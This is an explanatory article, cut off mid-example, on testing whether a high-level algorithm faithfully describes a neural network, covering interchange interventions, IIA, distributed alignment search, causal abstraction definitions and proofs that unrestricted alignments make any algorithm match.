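# Whether One High-Level Algorithm Can Fully Describe a Neural Network

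## Networks, algorithms and how the two are compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers try to describe this process as a short algorithm that a person can follow. For example, a network that always adds three numbers correctly might compute 1 + 3 + 5 by adding 1 and 3 first, or by adding 3 and 5 first. Both procedures give 9, so the output doesn't show which one the network used. The network could also use one procedure for small numbers and another for large ones. Researchers therefore need to find out which steps the network takes and whether a single algorithm describes them for every input.

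Researchers can print every weight and every intermediate number in such a network. In that sense, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about it. But those facts form a very long list of multiplications and additions, and nobody learns much from reading it. Researchers want a much shorter description that is still true of what happens inside the network.

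### What a network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same, while the activations differ from input to input. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations.

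Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, numerals, symbols) and keeps a list of numbers, called a running vector, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting values and everything that earlier layers have added. Attention, one of the operations inside a layer, copies information from one token's vector to another's. Without it, the network could not combine the 1 and the 3 in "1+3+5=". Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to do sums of this kind. The model has twelve layers and 768 numbers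 in each running vector. Their prompt takes up six tokens, which makes 4,608 activations after every layer.

The simplest way for the network to store 1 + 3 among the 4,608 numbers would be in a single neuron whose activation tracks the sum. Often no such neuron exists, because one neuron can help to represent several things at once. Another reason applies in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status. Layers read from it and write to it by linear operations, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a network that behaves the same way.

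A network may instead represent a quantity along a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of activations. For example, 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* might equal X + Y on every input even though neither activation *a* nor activation *b* tracks X + Y on its own. Several directions together span a linear subspace, a flat slice through the space of activation vectors. Elhage and colleagues note that layers can store different information in different subspaces of the same vector.

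### An algorithm as a causal model

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers write both in the same form, as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. Input variables depend on no other variable, and no other variable depends on the output variables. Everything in between is an intermediate variable. "Add X and Y, then add Z" has three inputs, one intermediate variable P and one output O:

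$$P = X + Y, \qquad O = P + Z$$

Pîslar and colleagues compare this model with alternatives, including one with P = Y + Z and O = X + P, and another with P = X + Z and O = P + Y. If each number runs from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs, and the three models give the same output on all of them. They differ only in what P holds, and so in what O would be if someone changed P.

Researchers can answer that kind of question in a causal model by intervening, which means overriding a variable's rule and setting its value directly. If they set P to 20 in the first model, with Z at 5, O becomes 25 whatever X and Y are. A network is also a causal model. Its activations are the variables, its weights supply the rules, and researchers can overwrite an activation as easily as they can reset P.

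An alignment between the two models specifies which activations represent each variable of the algorithm and how to read the variable's value from them. The alignment for inputs and outputs is already known, because the network's users know how to enter a 3 and read the answer. For P, it is a hypothesis that needs to be tested.

### Swapping a value between two runs

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers use the interchange intervention. They copy an internal value from the run on one input, the source input, into the run on another, the base input. Many authors call this activation patching, although some also use that name for overwriting activations with zeros or noise. The Stanford AI Lab explains the interchange intervention on its blog with a small network that adds numbers, using (1, 3, 5) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input.

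The algorithm's prediction takes three steps to work out:

1. On the base input, P = 1 + 3 = 4 and the output is 9.
2. On the source input, P = 4 + 5 = 9 and the output is 15.
3. Back on the base input, with P now set to 9 and Z still 5, the output is 9 + 5 = 14.

The researchers then do the same to the network. They run it on the source input and record the activations that supposedly stand for P. They then run it on the base input, replace those activations with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. The network passes if it outputs 14. Neither input gives 14 on its own, so the network cannot output 14 by ignoring the swap or by producing the source input's answer.

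A wrong answer can also indicate what the copied activations contain. The table shows the expected output for different contents, assuming the network adds up the rest correctly.

| What the copied activations hold | Value copied from the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 9 | 14 |
| X + Z | 10 | 13 |
| Y + Z | 11 | 12 |
| X alone | 4 | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | none | 9 |

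The number 12 appears twice, so this swap cannot distinguish Y + Z from X alone. The source (4, 5, 7) would distinguish them, because the two rows would then give 13 and 12. Since a single swap can give the same result for different variables, it is weak evidence, and researchers run a great many swaps.

The intermediate variable can also be something other than a partial sum. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) apply the test to the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry of 1, because 7 + 5 is more than 9, while 30 + 47 has a carry of 0. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first removes the extra 1 from the tens column, so the algorithm's answer drops from 42 to 32. A language model matches the algorithm in this case if it also outputs 32 after the corresponding swap.

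Probing, an older technique, trains a small classifier to predict a quantity such as X + Y from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Interchange interventions avoid this weakness because copying an unused value does not change the output.

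### Scoring the match

Each swap either gives the predicted output or fails to. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share that succeed:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{P\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here D is a set of pairs, each with a base input *b* and a source input *s*, and |D| is the number of pairs. The subscripted A is the algorithm's output on *b* when P is set to the value it has on *s*. N is the network's output on *b* when the activations aligned with P are set to the values they have on *s*. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

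With 1,000 possible inputs there are a million ordered pairs. Order matters because the swap above gives 14, whereas the reverse swap, copying P = 4 from (1, 3, 5) into (4, 5, 6), gives 10. For larger tasks researchers draw a random sample of pairs. An IIA of 1 over all pairs means that the network and algorithm agree on every swap of that variable under that alignment, but a score such as 0.7 has no equally clear interpretation.

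A network can give the correct output for every input and still have an IIA below 100%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, built a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs and is right in all four cases. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable for each input, and they aligned each variable with one neuron. Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 gave the predicted output, an IIA of 81.25%. The other six failed because the weights let each neuron pick up a little of the other input, and the total clears the threshold for "true" only when both neurons carry that small extra amount. In an ordinary run, two true inputs always supply it, but a value copied from another run may lack it.

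### Finding the right subspace

A low score has two possible causes: the algorithm may be wrong, or the researchers may have looked for its variable in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the second with another AND network, whose weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. With inputs x₁ and x₂ equal to 0 or 1, its two neurons compute, in rounded numbers,

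$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and the network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Two true inputs give 1.88, and every other input gives 1.28 or less, so the outputs are always right.

If we align h₁ with the first input and copy its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1), the algorithm predicts "true", because both of its variables are now true. But the network's total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false". Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates, x₁ and x₂. If we copy the first coordinate instead and then reverse the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the network outputs "true", as predicted. Every swap succeeds under this alignment, so the algorithm was right and looked wrong only because we had aligned its variables with single neurons.

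In two dimensions one can find the rotation by hand. For vectors of 768 numbers the same paper introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace by gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that also trains networks. The researchers choose a layer and a number of dimensions *k*, and start from *k* random directions at right angles to each other, which form the columns of a matrix R. If h_b and h_s are the activation vectors for the base and source inputs, the swap replaces h_b with

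$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

The new vector has the source's values inside the subspace and the base's values outside it. The network's later layers turn this vector into an output, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the algorithm's prediction, which is 14 in the running example. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce the loss over many pairs of inputs. This changes only the alignment, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

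Before DAS, researchers tested groups of neurons one at a time. Geiger and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The best groups of neurons found by the older search reached an IIA of 0.60, while the best learned subspaces reached 1.00. DAS still required trial and error to choose the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a follow-up on the language model Alpaca, describes a version that also learns this number.

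Later comparisons mostly favour DAS over its early competitors. One task in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, and the variable to find is the position of the right answer. In the language model Gemma-2 2B, DAS scored 77% on average across layers, compared with 63% for a learned selection of neurons and 51% for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of mostly inactive features. On the carry variable in the same model, however, all the methods averaged about 30%.

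A flat subspace may not be the right shape to look for. Geiger and colleagues warned in 2025 that assuming it is could rule out meaningful structure. They pointed to simple recurrent networks in which other researchers had found features that no linear method can identify. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains on the same benchmark from low-dimensional and non-linear methods, though all of these came from a single team.

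### Where the approach came from

Most of this method grew out of a series of papers by Atticus Geiger and co-authors. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced the interchange intervention and applied it to BERT, an early transformer. BERT's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, and some of the sentences contained "not". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the relation between the two differing words. At the most promising location in the network, the researchers ran about seven million swaps, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. They found four subsets of examples within which the network and the algorithm agreed on every swap, the largest with 98 examples.

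In 2021 Geiger and colleagues connected the test to causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one. Researchers have also applied this theory to weather patterns and human brains. Later work follows Geiger and colleagues' routine of proposing an algorithm, searching for an alignment, and checking it with swaps. IIA, which grades the result, and DAS, which automates the search, came later.

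## What a fully faithful account would require

An algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network if the two agree on every input and every intervention in a stated set. IIA tests only part of this, because it uses one kind of intervention and compares only the final outputs. The full definition compares all of the algorithm's variables with the network, and researchers use several versions that differ in how many interventions they include.

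### The condition as an equation

With N for the network and A for the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

- *i* is an intervention on the network. It sets the input and may also overwrite some activations.
- N with the subscript *i* is the network with that intervention in place. Solve gives the complete list of values that results, from the input through all the activations to the output.
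- τ (tau) translates such a list into values of the algorithm's variables. In the addition example, it turns certain activations into a value of P.
- ω (omega) translates the intervention itself, for instance from "overwrite these activations" into "set P to 9".
- A with the subscript ω(*i*) is the algorithm with the translated intervention in place.

Researchers can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls any mismatch between the two routes the abstraction error.

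For the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5), the right-hand side is X = 1, Y = 3, Z = 5, P = 9 and O = 14. The left-hand side is the same five variables read from the network when it runs on (1, 3, 5) with the copied activations in place. The condition requires all five values to match, whereas IIA depends only on whether O is 14.

### Limits on the translation and the interventions

The equation alone is a weak requirement because researchers can choose the translation and the set of interventions. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern describe two unrelated causal models that each satisfy the equation as a summary of the other. A false account can also satisfy it if the set of interventions is small. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which a high-level model still satisfies the equation after one of its causal links is removed.

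*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) notes that Beckers and Halpern's series of definitions of causal abstraction becomes successively more restrictive. One of them, constructive abstraction, is now widely used. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and the variable's value must be readable from that group alone. Any remaining activations go into a leftover group, which the algorithm ignores. The definition also requires the network and the algorithm to agree under every possible intervention on the algorithm.

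Networks often spread a quantity over many activations, so it can't always be assigned its own separate group of neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) therefore defines distributed abstraction, which applies the same rules after an invertible transformation of each layer, such as the rotations that DAS learns. The paper's input-restricted version only allows interventions that use internal values that arise when the network or algorithm runs on some input, possibly with other such values already swapped in. Practitioners usually test this version, which includes interchange interventions.

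For such tests, Geiger and colleagues derive the translation from the inputs. The activations an input produces stand for the value the algorithm computes on that input, and activations that no input produces have no translation. If two inputs produce the same activations for P but different values of P, no consistent translation exists and the abstraction fails.

Geiger and colleagues also built a small network by hand that meets the input-restricted condition exactly. It does the same two-pair equality task as the network in the DAS comparison. Each of the four positions holds one of three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. The algorithm has one intermediate variable for each pair. The network and the algorithm agreed on all 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for each variable, and on all 531,441 combinations when both variables were checked at once, each with its own source.

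### Six demands, from weak to strong

Two researchers who both call an account faithful may have checked very different things. In rough order of strength, they may demand:

1. the same outputs on the inputs they tested;
2. the same outputs on all inputs;
3. the same outputs under every interchange intervention;
4. the same outputs when activations take values that no input produces;
5. the right value for every intermediate variable as well as for the output;
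6. proof that the parts of the network outside the account have no effect.

An account can meet any of these demands and fail the next one.

Agreement on tested inputs can mislead even when the inputs are numerous. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on further pictures of the same kind, so an account based on the digits' shapes would have matched them perfectly. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, which produced pictures unlike any in the data. On 26% of these edits, the networks' labels differed from those implied by the shapes. No number of additional pictures of the original kind would have revealed this.

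Agreement on all inputs still leaves the intermediate steps open. Take two formulas with true-or-false inputs, "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)". Both are true exactly when C is true or when A and B are both true, so they give the same output on all eight inputs. But they compute different things along the way. The first has an intermediate variable P = (A and B), while the second has Q = (A or C) and R = (B or C). Suppose that all three inputs are true in the base and false in the source, and that we copy P or Q from the source:

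| Formula | Value copied | Final step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or C | P = false | false or true | true |
| (A or C) and (B or C) | Q = false | false and true | false |

The first formula is true whenever C is true, whatever P is, and the second is false whenever Q is false. Swaps can therefore distinguish two procedures that no ordinary input can tell apart, although sometimes several algorithms pass all the swaps too.

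Interchange interventions can also miss errors, because they only copy values that some input produces. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose intermediate variable M can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, although its two inputs only produce 0 and 2. The system outputs 1 if M is at least 2, but a false account puts the threshold at 1. The account is right about 0 and 2, the only values that can be copied from another run, so the error appears only if someone sets M to 1 directly.

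Constructive abstraction, unlike input-restricted abstraction, requires the high-level algorithm to match the network even when activations are set to values that no input produces. The weaker standard is reasonable if the account only has to explain ordinary runs, since a network's response to such values may have little to do with how it handles real inputs. The stronger standard matters to anyone who wants to control a network by adding to its activations, because this can push them outside the range that inputs produce.

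An account can also predict every output correctly and be wrong about an intermediate variable. Suppose a network decides whether X + Y is at least 10, where both numbers run from 1 to 10. The proposed algorithm computes S = X + Y and outputs "yes" if S is 10 or more. The network has an activation that equals the sum up to 10 and stays at 10 for larger sums. On the input (6, 8), S is 14 and the activation is 10. Both lead to "yes", and they still do when copied into runs on other inputs. Setting the activation to 14, a value no input produces, also gives "yes". No translation between the activation and S can fix this algorithm, because an activation of 10 would have to stand for every sum from 10 to 20. The network never computes the full sum, so a correct account would replace S with the sum capped at 10.

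The last demand concerns the leftover group. In another example from Méloux and colleagues, the account is a simple chain in which X sets M and M sets Y. The system really computes

$$Y = M \text{ or } (a \text{ xor } b)$$

where "xor" is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The account leaves out *a* and *b*. Both are false in ordinary runs, so the chain gives the right value for every variable and passes every swap of M. If someone makes *a* true and leaves *b* false, Y becomes true whatever M is. Constructive abstraction permits a leftover group without requiring anyone to test it. If researchers have covered every input, the leftover activations have already taken every value that inputs can give them. In practice researchers sample inputs, and an untried one might switch on the backup path.

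Khanzadeh and colleagues encountered a similar problem with a method for certifying accounts. Their procedure runs interventions for which the remaining candidate algorithms make different predictions, discards the candidates that are wrong, and stops when the rest make the same predictions for every permitted intervention within a resource limit. If the original candidates included the true account, those predictions are all correct. But some networks bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied. Certificates covering interventions on that unit could then be invalid without any warning, and twenty random checks refuted 69% of them.

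In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose a still stronger standard called mechanism-level abstraction. The algorithm must give correct results under intervention, and each of its rules must also correspond to its own piece of the network's computation. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard.

### When two inputs always agree

A small puzzle shows how much the choice of inputs matters. A network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. It copies X₁ to an internal variable X₃ and copies X₃ to the output, so X₂ has no effect on it. Researchers test the network only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). They propose an algorithm that copies Y₁ to Y₂ and Y₂ to the output. They align Y₁ with X₂, which is the wrong input, and Y₂ with X₃.

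| Input (X₁, X₂) | Intervention | Network: X₂, X₃, output | Algorithm: Y₁, Y₂, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | set X₃ and Y₂ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | set X₃ and Y₂ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), outside the tests | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The algorithm passes every test on the two permitted inputs, including the comparison of intermediate variables. But it wrongly identifies X₂, rather than X₁, as the cause of the output.

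A defender of the algorithm can answer that it is a valid abstraction on this domain, because it is right about both inputs and every permitted intervention, and nobody claimed anything about (1, 0). Accounts with a limited domain are also useful, since a network may have learned a rule that works on typical inputs and breaks on contrived ones. On this view, the algorithm only needs the explicit condition X₁ = X₂.

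Critics reply that the condition corrects the algorithm's predictions but not its explanation. People look inside a network partly to predict what it will do on new inputs. If they discover that it adds two numbers, they can predict its answer to a sum they have never tried. Someone who trusted this algorithm would predict 0 for (1, 0), but the network outputs 1. Even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), X₂ plays no part in producing the output.

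The equation holds on the two inputs, so the defender is right about the definition. But the critics have the stronger argument about explanation, because an exact match on a restricted domain may not identify the cause. Changing X₁ and X₂ separately solves this problem, and in this network it takes one extra input. With real data, researchers may not notice that two properties always occur together, as ink colour and digit size did in the pictures above. A finite list of inputs also cannot settle the question conclusively, because another network could behave identically on the whole list and differently on one further input.

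### Which measures detect a false account

Méloux and colleagues tested whether more than thirty existing measures can distinguish true accounts from false ones. They simulated ten systems with known high-level descriptions, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a gene network, the MOS 6502 computer chip and a transformer compiled from a known program. They wrote each alignment by hand, then altered the system, the description or the alignment to make the account false. Measures based on prediction error, probing or similar statistics did not consistently separate true accounts from false ones. Measures based on causal abstraction did best, though some also failed.

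The study also introduced a new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It samples interventions and averages the gap between the two sides of the abstraction equation. In the full version, some of the interventions also overwrite the leftover variables with random noise. The researchers compared it with the other measures on six small cases, each with one deliberate flaw:

| Flaw in the account | IIA | CAE without the noise test | Full CAE |
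|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that affects the number of prey | missed | missed | detected |
| Omits the backup path through *a* and *b* | missed | missed | detected |
| Gives the wrong value for an intermediate variable | missed | detected | detected |
| Claims that *m* affects *y* when it does not | detected | detected | detected |
| Is wrong about a value that no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
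| Denies that *m* affects *y* when it does | missed | detected | detected |

The wrong intermediate value shows why a perfect IIA does not prove that an abstraction is correct. The system computes *m* = 2*x* and then adds 3, while the false account computes *m* = 3*x*, takes two thirds of it and adds 3. Copying *m* from a source input makes both output 2*x* + 3, where *x* is the source's value, so every swap succeeds. But if *x* is 2, *m* is 4 in the system and 6 in the account. This error is milder than the one about capped sums, because multiplying the system's *m* by 1.5 in the translation would make the account correct. It counts as an error here because the study fixed the translation in advance.

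Two of the IIA results seem to depend on how the study implemented the measure. Swapping values between runs on real inputs could not detect an error about a value that no input produces. But it should reveal the error in an account in which *m* has no effect on *y*, because copying *m* changes the system's output but not the account's. These details don't affect IIA's main limitation, which is that it compares only outputs and never involves changing the parts of the system outside the account.

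The full CAE detected all six flaws, but the same researchers designed both the measure and the cases. Only two of the ten larger systems, the gene network and a logic circuit, had leftover variables, so there was nothing for the noise test to check in the other eight.

CAE also takes the alignment as given, and a contrived alignment can make a false account look true. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. Nothing in the model uses this neuron. Yet under an alignment that mixes it with the direction for singular and plural, swapping "man" for "woman" can change the verb from "is" to "are". The paper concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, even with linear alignments. If the alignment is unrestricted,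 almost any algorithm can fit almost any network.

### What a claim of full faithfulness must state

Whether an algorithm agrees with a network always depends on the tests used, so the claim "this algorithm fully describes the network" is incomplete on its own. It has to specify four things besides the alignment.

A fully faithful account would first need to describe the inputs, including any properties that always occur together in them. If the researchers tested a sample, they would also need to state how they drew it.

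A claim that an algorithm fully describes a network must include a list of the interventions used to test it. Swapping the value of one variable at a time is a weaker test than swapping several at once with values from different inputs, and both are weaker than setting activations to arbitrary values. Readers also need to know whether anyone intervened on the parts of the network that the algorithm doesn't describe.

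"Same output" can mean the same top-ranked answer or the same probability for every possible answer. A network could change its confidence from 99% to 51% after a swap and still give the predicted answer. If the account is supposed to describe the intermediate steps, the comparison has to include them too.

The tolerance sets how much disagreement the claim allows, either on average or in the worst case. An average can hide a rare but complete failure. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of interventions needed to expose a false account grows in inverse proportion to how often it errs. If one random intervention in a thousand would reveal a mistake, a 95% chance of finding one requires about 3,000 interventions. An account can therefore score perfectly on a few hundred interventions and still sometimes be wrong.

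For the addition network, a complete claim might cover all inputs with numbers from 1 to 10 and every interchange intervention on P, in a named subspace of a named layer. The claim could be that the network's top-ranked answer equals the algorithm's in every case. It would not cover what the network does with an 11, how confident it is in its answers, or how it responds to activations that none of these inputs produces.

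## Perfect matches that explain nothing

Some accounts meet the definition of an exact abstraction without explaining how the network works. In some of them, no result could show the algorithm to be wrong. In others, the alignment that maps the network to the algorithm performs the computation credited to the algorithm. If such accounts count, one algorithm can almost always fully describe a network.

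### Accounts that cannot be wrong

The simplest exact account of a network is the network itself. If every activation is a variable of the algorithm and the weights supply its rules, both sides of the abstraction equation are the same calculation. This account predicts the result of every intervention, even one that sets activations to values no input produces. But it is the long list of multiplications that researchers wanted to replace. Rewriting the activations with an invertible transformation gives another exact account that is no easier to read. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement alone is not enough to determine where the network represents each high-level variable.

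A lookup table lists the output for every input but none of the steps between them. The table for the addition network has 1,000 rows. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats such a table as a causal model with two variables, the input and the output, and notes that this model is a causal abstraction of the network. No swap can contradict it, because it has no intermediate variable to swap. The same is true of a trivial model that adds all three numbers in one step.

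An algorithm can include an intermediate variable and still not explain how a network computes its answers. Suppose the algorithm stores the whole input as P = (X, Y, Z) and then looks up the answer in a table, and that we align P with all 4,608 activations after some layer. If we copy all of these activations from the source run, the remaining layers repeat that run exactly, so the network gives the source's answer, as the algorithm predicts. The IIA is therefore 100%, as it would be for any layered network whose outputs match the table.

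People can also turn an imperfect account into a perfect one by adding exceptions, but someone who keeps adding them eventually ends up with a lookup table. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine a network that does the two-pair equality task but treats one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm that includes this exception matches the network exactly, unlike the general rule. They suggest that the general rule may still explain more, because it is simpler and lets us describe the exception as an error.

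### Any algorithm can match any network

These accounts are easy to recognise because the algorithm itself is uninformative. It is harder to see the problem when the algorithm is short and specific and the alignment is at fault. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem lets the alignment use any invertible transformation of each layer, however complicated. Its assumptions are:

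1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. This is true of all finite texts and of all digital images of a given size.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer retains complete information about the input.
3. At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the later layers rank that output strictly first.
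4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

None of them concerns how the network reaches its answers. The same paper proves that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. The researchers also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third can fail in theory, because a language model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some words first. Earlier research suggests that this is rare in practice.

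### How the proof works

In the addition network, for example, the 1,000 inputs can be numbered in order, so that (1, 3, 5) is number 25 and (4, 5, 6) is number 346. Because every input produces different activations, an alignment can replace the activation vector with coordinates that all equal the input's number. With one coordinate for P and one spare, the activations for (1, 3, 5) become (25, 25) and those for (4, 5, 6) become (346, 346). A translation table then converts the number into a value of P. If the algorithm is P = X + Y, the table maps 346 to 9, since 4 + 5 = 9.

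Copying P's coordinate from the second input into the run on the first gives (346, 25). An ordinary run always has the same number in both places, so ordinary runs don't determine which activations this mixed pair stands for. The network needs activations to continue, and the alignment can map the pair to any activation vector not already in use. It maps the pair to one from which the later layers output 14, the algorithm's prediction.

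The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. Small changes to the vector don't change the top-ranked answer, so uncountably many nearby vectors also work. The mixed pairs are countable because the inputs are, so each pair can have its own vector, which keeps the alignment invertible. For an algorithm with variables at several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to preserve information about the earlier variables.

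The same network would match other algorithms just as well. If the algorithm computes P = X + Z, the alignment assigns (346, 25) a vector that leads to 13, and for P = Y + Z it assigns one that leads to 12. The network's weights are identical in all three cases. Whoever builds the alignment must work out the algorithm's answer for every mixed pair in advance, so a perfect score shows only that they did this correctly.

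The proof needs the fifth assumption because an alignment cannot change an ordinary run. Without a swap, converting the activations to the new coordinates and back leaves them unchanged, so the network must get the right answer on its own. A swap between two different inputs always creates a mixed pair, and the alignment can be chosen to control what the network does with that pair. IIA is computed only from swaps, so in principle a network that cannot do the task at all could still score close to 100%.

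### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

The theorem proves that a suitable alignment exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignments of increasing complexity: single neurons, the rotations used in DAS, and reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs.

The researchers started with a small network trained to over 99% accuracy on the two-pair equality task. One algorithm for this task compares the two items in each pair, then compares the two results. With rotations as alignments, the algorithm's IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which could suggest that the network no longer stored the two comparisons separately there. With reversible networks as alignments, the IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The most complex alignments also reached over 80% on a network with random weights, where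 guessing would score about 50%. These scores came from inputs not used to train the alignments.

No alignment worked well for a different algorithm for the same task. This algorithm's only intermediate variable was a copy of the first of the four objects, and its IIA stayed near 50%. Even on the training data, IIA didn't exceed 55% with 1,280,000 examples, although it was over 99% with only 1,000. The researchers concluded that their reversible networks were probably too small for the complicated alignment this algorithm requires. That alignment was also harder to learn because the trained network produced very similar activations for inputs with the same two comparison results. A limited alignment therefore could not fit every algorithm in practice, although the theorem allows it in principle.

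The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout their training. The task is to name the person who receives an object. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one true-or-false variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. It outputs the second name if they do and the first if they don't.

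Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of all four sizes when reversible networks were used as alignments. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before, possibly because their activations had become too similar for the alignment to separate. The largest model began to get names right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer alignment gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

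The random models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not predict these results. The algorithm isn't an exact abstraction of these models either, because the two disagree whenever nobody intervenes. Anyone who also checked the network's ordinary accuracy would reject the match immediately. That check doesn't help with a trained network that gets the names right, where a complex alignment could still account for most of the match.

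In the main experiment, the training and test data shared no sentences, but they did share names. When the researchers used different names in each, they could no longer find an alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model, even with reversible networks. The trained model still matched perfectly under a reversible network and fairly well under a rotation. The random model's earlier high score therefore probably depended on test names that also appeared in the training data.

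These results suggest allowing only simple alignments such as rotations, penalizing explanations that need complex alignments, or testing explanations on new kinds of input.

### Allowing only linear alignments

Linear alignments rule out the construction in the proof because they cannot attach an arbitrary activation vector to every mixed pair. They also make practical sense because the next layer begins by multiplying activations by weights, so it can extract a quantity stored along a direction in a single step. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used rotations to distinguish two algorithms that always give the same output. One computes "(A and B) or (B and C)" and the other "B and (A or C)", where each letter stands for whether two objects are equal. The second had higher IIA, especially in later layers, where the first approached 50%.

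The remedy assumes that networks store the relevant quantities linearly. If a network doesn't, a correct algorithm will get a low score. Other researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though some features need more than one dimension. Sutter and colleagues' results intuitively favour linear alignments, but they say they cannot formalise this intuition. Their linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear alignments can learn part of the task.

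Linear alignments can produce false matches too, as in the earlier case of the unused gender neuron. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that all it takes is one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, even if the network never connects them. The carried 1 in two-digit addition makes a simple example. Suppose that an activation *c* is 1 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. Another activation, *s*, is normally 0, and later layers add 10*s* to the answer. Take the new coordinates

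$$u = c + s, \qquad w = c$$

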